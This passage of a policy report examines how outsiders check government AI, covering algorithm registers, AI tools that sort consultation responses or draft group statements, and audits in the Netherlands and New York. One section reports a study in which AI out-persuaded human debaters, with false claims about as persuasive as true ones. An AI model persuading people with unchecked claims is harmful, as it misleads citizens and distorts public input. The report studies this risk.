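$$N \approx \frac{r \times s}{m}$$

Norway's register had 179 records, so the estimate is $179 \times 65 / 48$, or about 242 systems. The register contains roughly three-quarters of them. Britain's register had 133 records in mid-2026, so the estimate is $133 \times 135 / 6$, or nearly 3,000 systems. The register would contain less than 5% of them.

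The British figure is too rough to rely on. The formula assumes that both lists sample the same systems independently, but the European collection includes many pilots and may cover organisations that don't have to register. The researchers may also have missed matches when a system appeared under two names. Das and Guha warn that a low overlap may reflect different definitions instead of mistakes. An audit office could produce a better figure by using a more suitable second list, such as a department's record of payments to software suppliers.

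In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the first edition of Canada's federal AI register. The systems came from 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may not use AI, but readers can't tell them apart from organisations that use it and did not report it. Chinook, a widely criticised tool that the immigration department uses to help process visa and permit applications, does not appear by name. It may be listed under another name, but an applicant who searches for "Chinook" will not find it.

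Australia has the same ambiguity. The Australian Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it. The other 19 may not have been using their authority, but the people affected by their decisions had no way to know. The government also has a library of AI uses, which Das and Guha had to leave out because only members can see it.

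The Dutch national register has grown quickly. It began with just over a hundred algorithms from twelve organisations, according to Compact's *Beyond transparency*. PrivacyWeb's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* reports the Dutch data protection authority's finding that, by the time the register had 1,000 algorithms, more than half of municipalities and over three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered none. Only 5% of the registered algorithms had a fundamental rights assessment. The authority called for compulsory registration.

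By mid-2026 the Dutch register had 1,507 records, but registration was still voluntary. More entries do not show that agencies assess more of their systems, and there is no newer figure to compare with the 5%. The AI Act's duty to carry out such assessments has been postponed, so it could not yet have raised that percentage.

### What Canada's entries leave out

Canada's government presented its register partly as a way for departments to avoid duplicating one another's work. A short description of each tool is enough for that purpose, and Das and colleagues found that most entries contain little more.

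About 86% of the registered systems are for government employees, who must interpret most of the output. The register entries rarely explain how those employees are trained or what they should do when a result looks wrong. One border agency tool, SSAName3, draws on 28 banks of personal data and flags travellers and goods as high-risk, but its entry says almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller stopped because of a flag could not tell from the entry whether the officer had been free to ignore it.

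Entries also differ in how much uncertainty they acknowledge. Some describe a system as a pilot or an experiment. Others stress reliability even when the task is prone to error, such as checking identity documents, and many do not mention errors or limits. About a quarter do not specify what data the system uses.

Apart from that last figure, these findings come from careful interpretation rather than measurement. One researcher coded the entries first and the team resolved disagreements by discussion, but they did not test whether independent readers would classify the entries the same way. The study also covers only what the register contains, so a department could have excellent training that it did not mention there.

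Canada's Directive makes departments publish impact assessments, and a register could link to them. But Das and colleagues found few completed assessments in the register, and they cite a study in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a publicly available assessment. The Directive may not have applied to all 303 tools, but such a low figure suggests that many required assessments are missing.

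### One Dutch entry, examined from outside

The Canadian study shows what is missing across many entries. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked what potential users of a register could do with a single entry. They chose the entry for Avola, which a Dutch city uses in welfare decisions. Avola applies the written rules to a person's data and recommends whether they qualify, and a caseworker makes the decision.

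The study had eight participants: four city employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office and two people from civil society organisations. In workshops, six of them corrected and added to a map of the system that the study team had drawn mainly from the register. The team then worked out how somebody might wrongly lose a benefit and fail to get the decision corrected.

The entry stated that the city had assessed fundamental rights and data protection, but gave no detail beyond the word "Yes" for each. The civil society participants wanted to know who had taken part, when the assessments took place and whether they still applied to the current version of the software. They also noted that the entry stressed that caseworkers have the final say, but didn't describe the conditions under which they decide. If caseworkers who disagree with Avola have to write a justification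 under time pressure, their power to overrule it may be weaker than the entry suggests.

The ombudsman's staff had less use for the register's technical information, and improving it would not have helped them much. One said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power" and that ombudsmen care more about what happens to a person than about how a system works.

The city then let the researchers read the rights assessment. In answer to a question about which error measures the city had used, officials had written that errors happened but were too marginal to quantify. Nobody can know that errors are marginal without counting them. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and their examples of lost benefits are hypothetical. But an ombudsman who obtained the same document through a formal request would still have no error rate to compare with complaints.

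### False reassurance or useful discipline?

Critics worry that registers make the public less alert. De Troya and colleagues argue that merely declaring an assessment can create "a false sense of security". For example, a reader of the Avola entry would naturally assume that the city had measured the errors. Peljto and colleagues review earlier criticism that the first Amsterdam and Helsinki registers mostly listed uncontroversial tools and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. A list of chatbots and parking cameras could lead residents to think their city did nothing riskier.

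None of these studies measured how residents' trust changed after they read a register, so it is unclear whether registers reassure them. It is also possible that hardly anyone reads one. The evidence for the criticism is stronger on what entries omit than on how they affect the public.

Defenders of registers point to the effect of registration inside agencies. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) studied 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, some from public organisations that fill in registers and others from watchdogs and oversight authorities that might use them. She found that organisations disclose selectively and that watchdogs and authorities do not find the registers useful. She also found a potential disciplining effect, because officials who have to record a system's legal basis and risks must first find out what they are. She concludes that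 registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

Amsterdam's staff make a similar case in an interview with NL Digital Government, describing registration as the start of an internal discussion about safeguards. Nieuwenhuizen's interviews are better evidence because Amsterdam's staff run the process they praise. Even her interviews show only that such an effect is plausible, since measuring it would require comparing agencies that register their systems with similar agencies that do not. Such an internal safeguard may prevent some bad decisions, but it does not help an outsider who believes that the agency has made one.

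Agencies also have a reason to keep some entries vague. Staff at ACM, a Dutch regulator, told NL Digital Government that they describe some algorithms only in broad terms because companies could otherwise learn how to avoid detection. That risk doesn't justify hiding error rates, just as it doesn't for welfare fraud software.

### Has an entry ever led to a challenge?

The clearest example comes from Britain, where Amnesty International UK used information from the register in *Automated Racism*, its 2025 investigation of police data and algorithms. Pi and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that civil society can use the register to question government systems. They also learned from it that DARAT was on hold. They do not report that any force changed or withdrew a tool because of its register entry.

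The Avola study is a second, smaller example. Researchers started from a register entry with little detail, asked for the document behind it and discovered that the city had not measured errors. The entry was useful because it showed them what to ask for, but they got the document because the city chose to cooperate. A less willing city could have made them file a freedom of information request and wait.

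Registers also support research on whole governments. Without them, nobody could have calculated that 21% of Canadian systems use personal data or that 46 depend on Microsoft. A parliament can use these figures to ask about privacy or reliance on one supplier, even when individual entries are poor.

None of the studies of Canada, Germany, Britain or the Dutch city describes a government that stopped or corrected a system because of something somebody read in a register. Such cases may exist but go unreported, because an official who quietly fixes a problem after a journalist's call is unlikely to say why. By contrast, journalists revealed the most important facts about Smart Check, and a lawsuit ended SyRI.

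### What an entry would need to contain

Participants' questions about Avola suggest what to add. In the table below, the middle column describes the existing entry and the last describes what would let an outsider take the next step.

| Question | What the Avola entry offers | What an outsider could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone assessed the harm it could do? | "Yes" | The assessment itself, with its date, the software version and who took part |
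| How often is it wrong? | No figure | Error rates for different groups, and how the city measured them |
| Can staff overrule it? | Caseworkers have the final say | How often they overrule it, and how much time they have for each case |
| How can someone object? | A complaints procedure | Who handles complaints, how many there are, how many succeed and whether anyone looks for common causes |

Every entry should also give the system's legal basis, any name by which the public knows it, and the date of the last check. Old versions should remain available so that a person who received a decision two years ago can see what the agency claimed at the time. Agencies should have to explain anything they leave out, as a survey of EU registers cited by Peljto and colleagues recommends.

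For general policy advice, the most useful addition to a register would be the forecasts themselves, with the date officials received them. Other experts could then compare, for example, what a pandemic model predicted with what happened. The entry should also record which goals and cost settings officials used.

To make the list more complete, governments could require every public body to report once a year, even if only to confirm that it uses no such systems. Someone outside the agency would then check a sample of the entries and compare the list with purchasing records. False or missing reports should have consequences. China's rule that an unregistered service may not launch could also work for new government systems, with an exception for emergencies.

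This information would still need readers with time and expertise. The Dutch data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that councils, audit offices, ombudsmen and the media have limited capacity to check public AI systems, and that council members doubt their own knowledge of AI. To make its register more useful, a city could pay for a specialist who works for the council instead of the executive. It could also give the council, the ombudsman and the audit office a right to see the documents behind any entry within a fixed number of days.

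## What if AI is used in the consultation or parliament that does the checking?

Outsiders can check a government's system only if they form their own view of it. Citizens must be able to report that a policy is hurting them, and legislators must be able to doubt a minister's forecast. This is harder if software condenses the citizens' complaints or the legislators' briefing comes from the same kind of model as the forecast.

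Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a ministry overlooks a serious fault in a policy with probability $q = 0.2$, and a parliamentary committee is equally likely to overlook it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the fault 4% of the time. If they rely on the same AI-generated summary, their mistakes will tend to coincide. With a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the probability that both miss it is

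$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

The fault gets through 12% of the time when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 20% of the time when $\rho$ is 1. In the second case, the committee adds nothing, although its members are as capable as before.

### Consult: sorting what the public wrote

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses.

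1. Software groups all the answers to a question by topic and produces a list of themes.
2. Officials who work on the policy read the list and can merge, split, add or rename themes.
3. A large language model assigns each answer to one or more of the approved themes.
4. Reviewers see an answer with Consult's themes already ticked, and change the ticks if they disagree.
5. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

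The evaluations measure agreement with an F1 score. For each answer, let $TP$ be the number of themes that both Consult and the reviewer chose, $FP$ the number that only Consult chose, and $FN$ the number that only the reviewer chose. Then

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

If the reviewer chose themes A and C and Consult chose only A, the score is 2/3. Perfect agreement scores 1.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) covers Consult's first live use, in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. A second *Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025) covers a reform of disability benefits. The government announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives scores for a review of the water industry.

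| Responses | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier test |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Benefits campaign, first phase | About 0.42 and 0.46 | About 0.48 |
| Benefits campaign, second phase | About 0.86 | Not measured |

Consult's scores look good, given how often people disagree about what a response means. But some of the agreement may be automation bias, because the reviewers saw Consult's ticks before making up their own minds and typically spent about 20 seconds on each answer. In the benefits evaluation, the two figures also come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between.

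Consult's score on the campaign responses, which people submitted through another organisation's website, roughly doubled between the phases. Better themes could explain the rise, but so could reviewers leaving more of Consult's ticks unchanged, and the evaluation can't separate the two. Having reviewers code a sample without seeing Consult's answers could settle the question.

The Scottish evaluation provides more evidence about lost opinions. The label "Other" was for answers that contained something outside the list of themes, though reviewers also used it for negative comments and sometimes by mistake. Reviewers applied it 793 times and Consult 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded some people as giving no reason when a reviewer thought they had. Reviewers later noticed that most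 of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult had condensed.

For the benefits consultation, officials chose themes from the long list, and reviewers found something outside the agreed themes in 4.5% of answers. That is a clear improvement, but it still amounts to about 3,200 of the 70,738 answers in that phase. The rate was almost the same for people who reported a disability (4.41%) and people who did not (4.39%). This is reassuring, but disability was the only characteristic the Incubator tested.

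Both evaluations put more weight on the order of the themes than on exact counts, because officials mainly want to know which themes came up most often. Consult and the reviewers usually ranked the themes in a similar order. In one Scottish question, though, Consult put theme A first, with 318 mentions to theme B's 277, while the reviewers put B first, with 329 to A's 250. The benefits evaluation left themes with under 5% of responses out of this comparison, so it doesn't show how well Consult ranks rarer concerns.

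Reviewers checked every answer in the Scottish consultation, but probably not in the water review. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking them. At the Scottish reviewers' median of 23 seconds a response, 22 hours is enough to check about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total. The water review contributed to the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

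Outsiders can inspect the code and evaluations of Consult, the government's AI tool for analysing consultation responses. The science ministry has also published a transparency record for it, DSIT's *Consult*. But the team that built the tool also wrote the evaluations, which contain scores and counts rather than the responses themselves. Outsiders can run the software on other data, but they can't use these documents to repeat the government's analysis.

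### The Habermas Machine: writing what a group agrees on

Consult leaves people's words as they wrote them, while the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind, writes a new text that a divided group might endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. Software treats these rankings as votes in a simulated election and keeps the winner. The system repeats this to get four statements and shows them to the group, whose members give their actual rankings. They then criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts revised versions for another vote.

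The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and offered a bonus, but they weren't professionals. They also wrote shorter statements, though the machine's statements still received more endorsement after a correction for length.

Groups also became less divided, with an average change equivalent to moving from a 60–40 split to 64–36. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not change. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism.

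The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements caused such shifts. Assemblies run by people also change minds, and are meant to. But a government that consults the public this way learns what people think after they have used the machine, so it should also report what they thought before. This assembly heard no expert witnesses and the machine can't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may produce a well-written statement of that belief.

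Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) criticise the voting rule in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. The rule favours majorities, so the minority has influence only on average. Suppose 99 of 100 drafts are neutral and one insults a minority. If voters see the neutral drafts as interchangeable, the rule treats them much like a single option, and a slim majority that prefers the insulting draft can make it win.

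Their alternative gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition $T$ among $n$ people can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the possible statements to it, namely more than

$$1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

Three people out of ten can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. They can rule out what they dislike most, but they can't dictate the result. This was tested on preferences generated by ChatGPT, not on real groups. Who chooses the model that supplies the possible statements also matters, because a slanted set would change which ones a minority can block.

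Some critics object to the aim of consensus itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the political theorist Volpe thinks that seeking consensus may conflict with deliberation in which people remain free to disagree. Using AI may also discourage some people from taking part. In a study of 1,850 people in Germany, described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They didn't see any real AI output, but if sceptics did stay away, a deliberation about government AI would lack the people most likely to object to it.

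*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that the questions and data are public. Other researchers can therefore check the statistics, but they can't rerun the original machine because DeepMind has not released Chinchilla, the language model it uses.

### Ulysses: AI inside a parliament

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has been developing a set of AI tools called Ulysses since 2018. When a deputy asks the Chamber's staff to draft a bill, Ulysses can search for similar bills and earlier requests. It also helps process comments that citizens leave in the Chamber's online polls about bills. If the search misses an important precedent, the deputy may never learn about it.

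Researchers working with the Chamber have published some of the data and test results, so outside programmers can try to do better. Such tests can show whether software finds the right document or recognises that a comment opposes a bill, but not whether deputies end up with an accurate picture of public opinion.

In its *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (December 2024), the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to begin with small, low-risk projects, assess risks, train members and staff, and keep people in charge of decisions. The guidelines are voluntary, so each parliament supervises its own tools. Giving that job to a government regulator would be dangerous, because ministers could gain influence over the body that holds them to account. A parliament could instead ask a university to test its tools and report to every party.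 It could also let opposition members see what the software was asked and what it returned.

### Could AI change the opinions themselves?

Even perfect sorting is little use if AI has already changed what people think. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, led from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI and human persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first released in June 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, mostly about British policy. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

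AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

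In September 2026, the researchers surveyed many of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a consultation or a vote in parliament can take place before an effect wears off.

The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. Consult doesn't argue with anyone, and the Habermas Machine shows people a few short statements designed to win the whole group's approval, so the study doesn't measure how much either tool distorts opinion. It is more relevant to a chatbot that helps residents write their responses or answers a legislator's questions. A chatbot instructed to be neutral might have a much smaller effect, but this would need testing. The study also suggests that a lobby group could get around Consult's safeguards by using AI to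 persuade people before they respond, since Consult would still sort their new opinions correctly.

### AI that helps the overseers

The same technology could make oversight cheaper. Caputo argues that AI could translate technical material into plain language, show the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions, and let courts, legislators and the public search huge records. He gives no measurements, but Consult's costs make his argument plausible. One person checking 50,000 responses at 23 seconds each would need about 320 hours. A small charity that had the responses could sort them with Consult's open code for a few hundred pounds, then spend its time on those that seemed most important.

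Reducing the time and effort that public participation takes could matter a great deal. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how patients, doctors and others in the United States helped remake the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. The new version weighs ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. This was successful public scrutiny of a system that affects individuals, but it took 20 years.

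Overseers can reduce the risk by using AI for tasks where mistakes are easy to see. If software flags a contradiction between pages 40 and 900 of a ministry's evidence, a clerk can check it by reading both pages. If it condenses 900 pages into two, nobody can see what is missing without reading the original. It is therefore safer to use AI to find passages that a person should read than to rely on its summaries in place of the evidence.

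### How much power does the public have?

An accurate summary doesn't oblige a minister to do anything. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, that grades how much of a decision a person with sole authority has handed to a democratic process. The scale was designed for decisions about AI, but it also works for the benefits consultation whose responses Consult sorted.

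| Level | What the democratic process does | What this could mean for benefits |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Ministers decide alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Ministers ask a question, read the answers and do what they think best |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision, which ministers can change or veto only under rules set in advance | A citizens' assembly writes the eligibility rules, and ministers may veto them on listed grounds |
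| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The assembly's rules take effect if they are feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically and makes a binding decision | Any plan to score claimants with software triggers an assembly |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such processes happen | Several democratic bodies share control and check one another |

The benefits consultation is at L1 at most, however well Consult works, because ministers chose the questions and could ignore the answers. It may not even qualify as a democratic process in Ovadya and colleagues' sense, because that requires a kind of equality among participants at an essential stage, and a consultation includes only people who choose to respond.

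Consult can improve the quality of the process, which has a separate grade in the framework. The criteria include whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can follow it. Consult's open code helps outsiders follow the process, but it doesn't make the respondents more representative.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving a flawed process to a higher level can lock in a bad decision. AI errors would also become more serious at higher levels. A minister who receives a distorted summary at L1 may still hear the truth from members of parliament or the press, but a mistake in an AI-drafted statement at L3 could become a binding rule.

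### Keeping the check independent

Publishing the raw responses would let anyone repeat the analysis. The department should ask for permission on the consultation form, and remove names and other identifying details before publishing. Some benefit claimants describe their illness and circumstances so precisely that they could be identified even without their names. For those responses, the department could give an ombudsman and approved researchers secure access instead.

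Someone outside the department should also draw a random sample of responses for people to code before they see the AI's answers. If one respondent in 200 raises a particular point, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Coding 600 responses at two minutes each would take 20 hours, slightly less than the experts spent on the water review.

A second tool can catch mistakes that only the first one makes. In Britain, the second tool could be the system that the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute have already developed, described in the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool CAT evaluation*. Highways Magazine's *DfT eyes annual savings AI consultation analysis tool* reports over 92% raw agreement with human experts. That figure isn't comparable with an F1 score. If it counts each theme as a separate yes-or-no choice, then when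 an expert picks one theme from a list of 15 and the tool picks a different one, they still agree on the other 13, or 87%.

The two tools should use different language models from different suppliers, or they may make the same mistakes. People can then read the responses on which the tools disagree, and a few on which they agree.

The report should cover minority views separately, because a ranking by frequency puts them last. If 40 of 50,000 respondents point out that a new rule would cut off benefits for people on dialysis, a random sample of 600 responses would probably include none of theirs. Officials should therefore read every response that fits no theme, list the rare themes with examples, and reply to each serious objection, however few people raised it. If a tool like the Habermas Machine has drafted a joint statement, members who reject it should be able to publish their own beside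 it.

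## How can one tell whether external oversight works?

Oversight corrects a fault only if the overseer looks at the right system, notices the fault and gets the agency to fix it. An assessment has to measure each of those steps, as well as how long they take and what they cost. Counting a government's oversight bodies and the reports they publish does not show whether anyone is better protected.

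### From 1,000 faults to 120

Let $c$ be the share of systems that an overseer examines, $d$ the share of the faults in them that it finds, and $r$ the share of those findings that the agency acts on. If faults are spread evenly across systems, the share of all faults that oversight removes is

$$c \times d \times r$$

Suppose a government's systems contain 1,000 faults. The overseer examines 60% of the systems, which contain 600 of the faults. It finds half of these, or 300, and the agencies correct 40% of what it finds, or 120. Oversight has removed only 12% of the faults, even though each of the three rates was at least 40%.

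| | Coverage | Detection | Correction | Faults removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Much better auditors | 60% | 90% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Much better follow-up | 60% | 50% | 80% | 24% |
| Excellent auditors whom agencies ignore | 60% | 90% | 10% | 5.4% |

A strong audit with weak follow-up therefore achieves little. A government that can fund only one improvement should usually raise the lowest of the three rates, unless doing so is unusually expensive.

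The formula is crude. An overseer who starts with the most dangerous systems may cover only 20% of systems but most of the serious faults. The formula also leaves out deterrence. An agency that expects an audit may fix its software beforehand.

Delay reduces the harm that correction prevents. If each fault would harm people at a steady rate for five years and the agency corrects it after two, correction prevents only three-fifths of the harm, and the 12% becomes about 7%. An overseer that spends €600,000 to get 120 faults corrected pays €5,000 per fault. That is good value if a typical fault would cost benefit claimants €20,000, but not if it would cost them €500. The calculation should include the time agency staff spend answering questions.

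### How to measure them

The detection rate is the hardest to measure because nobody has a list of the faults an audit missed. Researchers and auditors use several methods to estimate it, and each method misses different things.

| Method | What the examiner does | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Compares a system and its paperwork with a list of requirements | Whether the agency has the required controls | Harm that the requirements don't mention |
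| Planted faults | Puts known errors into a test copy, or makes invented complaints, and counts how many the overseer catches | The detection rate | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Before and after | Measures errors before oversight begins and again later | Whether results changed | Whether oversight caused the change |
| Case reconstruction | Traces one failure through documents and interviews | Where the process broke down | How common such failures are |
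| Survey | Asks agencies, staff or citizens | What they know, believe or have experienced | Faults they haven't noticed or would rather not report |

Small tests with planted errors measure auditors' detection rate only roughly. If auditors find 10 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones.

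Comparing results before and after oversight begins also requires a group of similar offices without it. Suppose wrongful refusals fall from 4% to 3% in offices that get a new overseer, and from 4% to 3.4% in similar offices that don't. Something else, perhaps better software, accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the fall, so oversight probably contributed about 0.4 points rather than the full point. The number of complaints is an even less reliable guide, because a good ombudsman can increase it by making it easier to complain.

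Mökander and Axente distinguish audits of a system's code, of the reasoning behind its decisions, and of its effects on people. A system can pass the first two kinds of audit and still harm people.

### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines central government for parliament. In 2022 it published a compliance audit of nine algorithms that agencies were using. The government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors had drawn one up in 2021 with the help of many government organisations. *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* (Irrgang, 2021) presents the list's five perspectives: governance, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics.

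The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine algorithms met the requirements. One decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to number plates and one checks benefit payments. The driving system makes decisions automatically, so its result shows that even a system with direct effects on people can meet the requirements.

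The other six failed for various reasons. The police did not check for bias in their Crime Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced its algorithm for judging passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the algorithm worked, which could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

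The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found failures of control, but the auditors did not count how many people these had harmed. According to the report, they chose algorithms with a large impact on citizens and a high risk of irresponsible use, and wanted a mix of types and policy areas. The result therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are unsafe.

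The minister responsible for digital government took immediate action after the audit and promised to work with the agencies. But the Court found the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to contradict the minister's intentions. So a minister's acceptance of an audit is weak evidence that the audited agencies will correct anything.

Correction can also create new problems. The Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm for assessing applications for personal care budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A tally of systems that an overseer has shut down would count this as a success but omit what replaced the algorithm.

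#### What 70 organisations knew about their own systems

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations about AI. Its *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports 433 systems, of which 167 were experiments and 141 had been retired. The full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, puts the number in use at 120. All 70 organisations replied, but they supplied the information themselves, so the survey can't show what they left out.

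For 35% of the systems in use, or about 42, nobody knew whether they met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal. The organisations also said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. If an agency has never decided what success would be for a system, an outside auditor can't easily say whether the system fails.

The survey gives another reason not to judge oversight by counting shutdowns. The organisations said that 82 of the 141 systems they had stopped using performed as expected or better. Some were dropped for lack of capacity to develop them further. A fall in the number of systems could therefore reflect staff shortages at agencies rather than effective oversight.

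Only 5% of the 433 systems were in the public Algorithm Register, and the Court concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The Court itself examines only three algorithms a year, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate it would need 40 years to examine 120 systems once. The comparison is rough, because the Court also audits algorithms that don't count as AI, and it can choose the ones that matter most. The organisations it chooses know in advance, so they have time to put their paperwork in order but probably not to rebuild a bad model.

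Serious faults have continued to appear. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors criticised the Dutch probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk that offenders would commit further crimes (Dutch News, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). The data protection authority had earlier complained that "very little has changed" since a parliamentary inquiry into the child care benefits scandal (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). That is an experienced regulator's judgement, but nobody has counted faults in the same way over several years, so faults may be becoming rarer while inspectors find a larger share of them.

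### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful example because outsiders have tested both compliance with the law and the agency that enforces it. The law governs hiring and promotion rather than government decisions. It applies mostly to private companies, but also to city agencies when they act as employers.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates to hire an independent auditor every year to check for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators commonly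 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, but Local Law 144 lets employers keep using a tool whatever its ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers, which left them with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

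The study can't show whether the 95% of employers that published no audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces a person's judgement or substantially assists it, for example by carrying more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If the law applied to 36 of the 391 employers, about half of those had published an audit, but the share falls to a tenth if it applied to 180. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.

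Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a ratio that low, because it could help a rejected candidate sue. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool. This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that employers publish selectively, so the published ratios are not a sound basis for estimating how biased hiring tools are in general.

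*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) identifies another gap in the city's rules, which specify what an audit must report but largely leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same tool and produce results that can't be compared.

#### Testing the enforcer

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. New York State's Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's summary of the audit, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports two tests that other countries could copy.

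In one test, auditors called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and operators misrouted 75% of the calls. The department relied on complaints to find violations, so most of its information never reached its staff. It could therefore infer almost nothing about employers' behavior from a low number of complaints.

The second test repeated the department's own review of the bias audits that 32 companies had published. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one that the department found, the department had detected about 6% of them. The true rate could be higher, since some of the potential problems may turn out to be lawful, or lower, since the state auditors may have missed some too. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology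 office, so it could improve without a new law.

Several of these lessons apply to governments' own systems. A rule that lets an agency decide whether its tool counts as AI has the same weakness as one that lets an employer decide. State auditors found this problem in New York's own agencies. *New York State needs better oversight* (2025) mentions one agency that denied using AI because it did not count its tool as AI, and another that had never tested the accuracy of the software it used to recognise people by voice. A policy of informing people and letting them choose is even weaker in government than in hiring, because benefit claimants can't go elsewhere.

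### Do agencies act on what auditors find?

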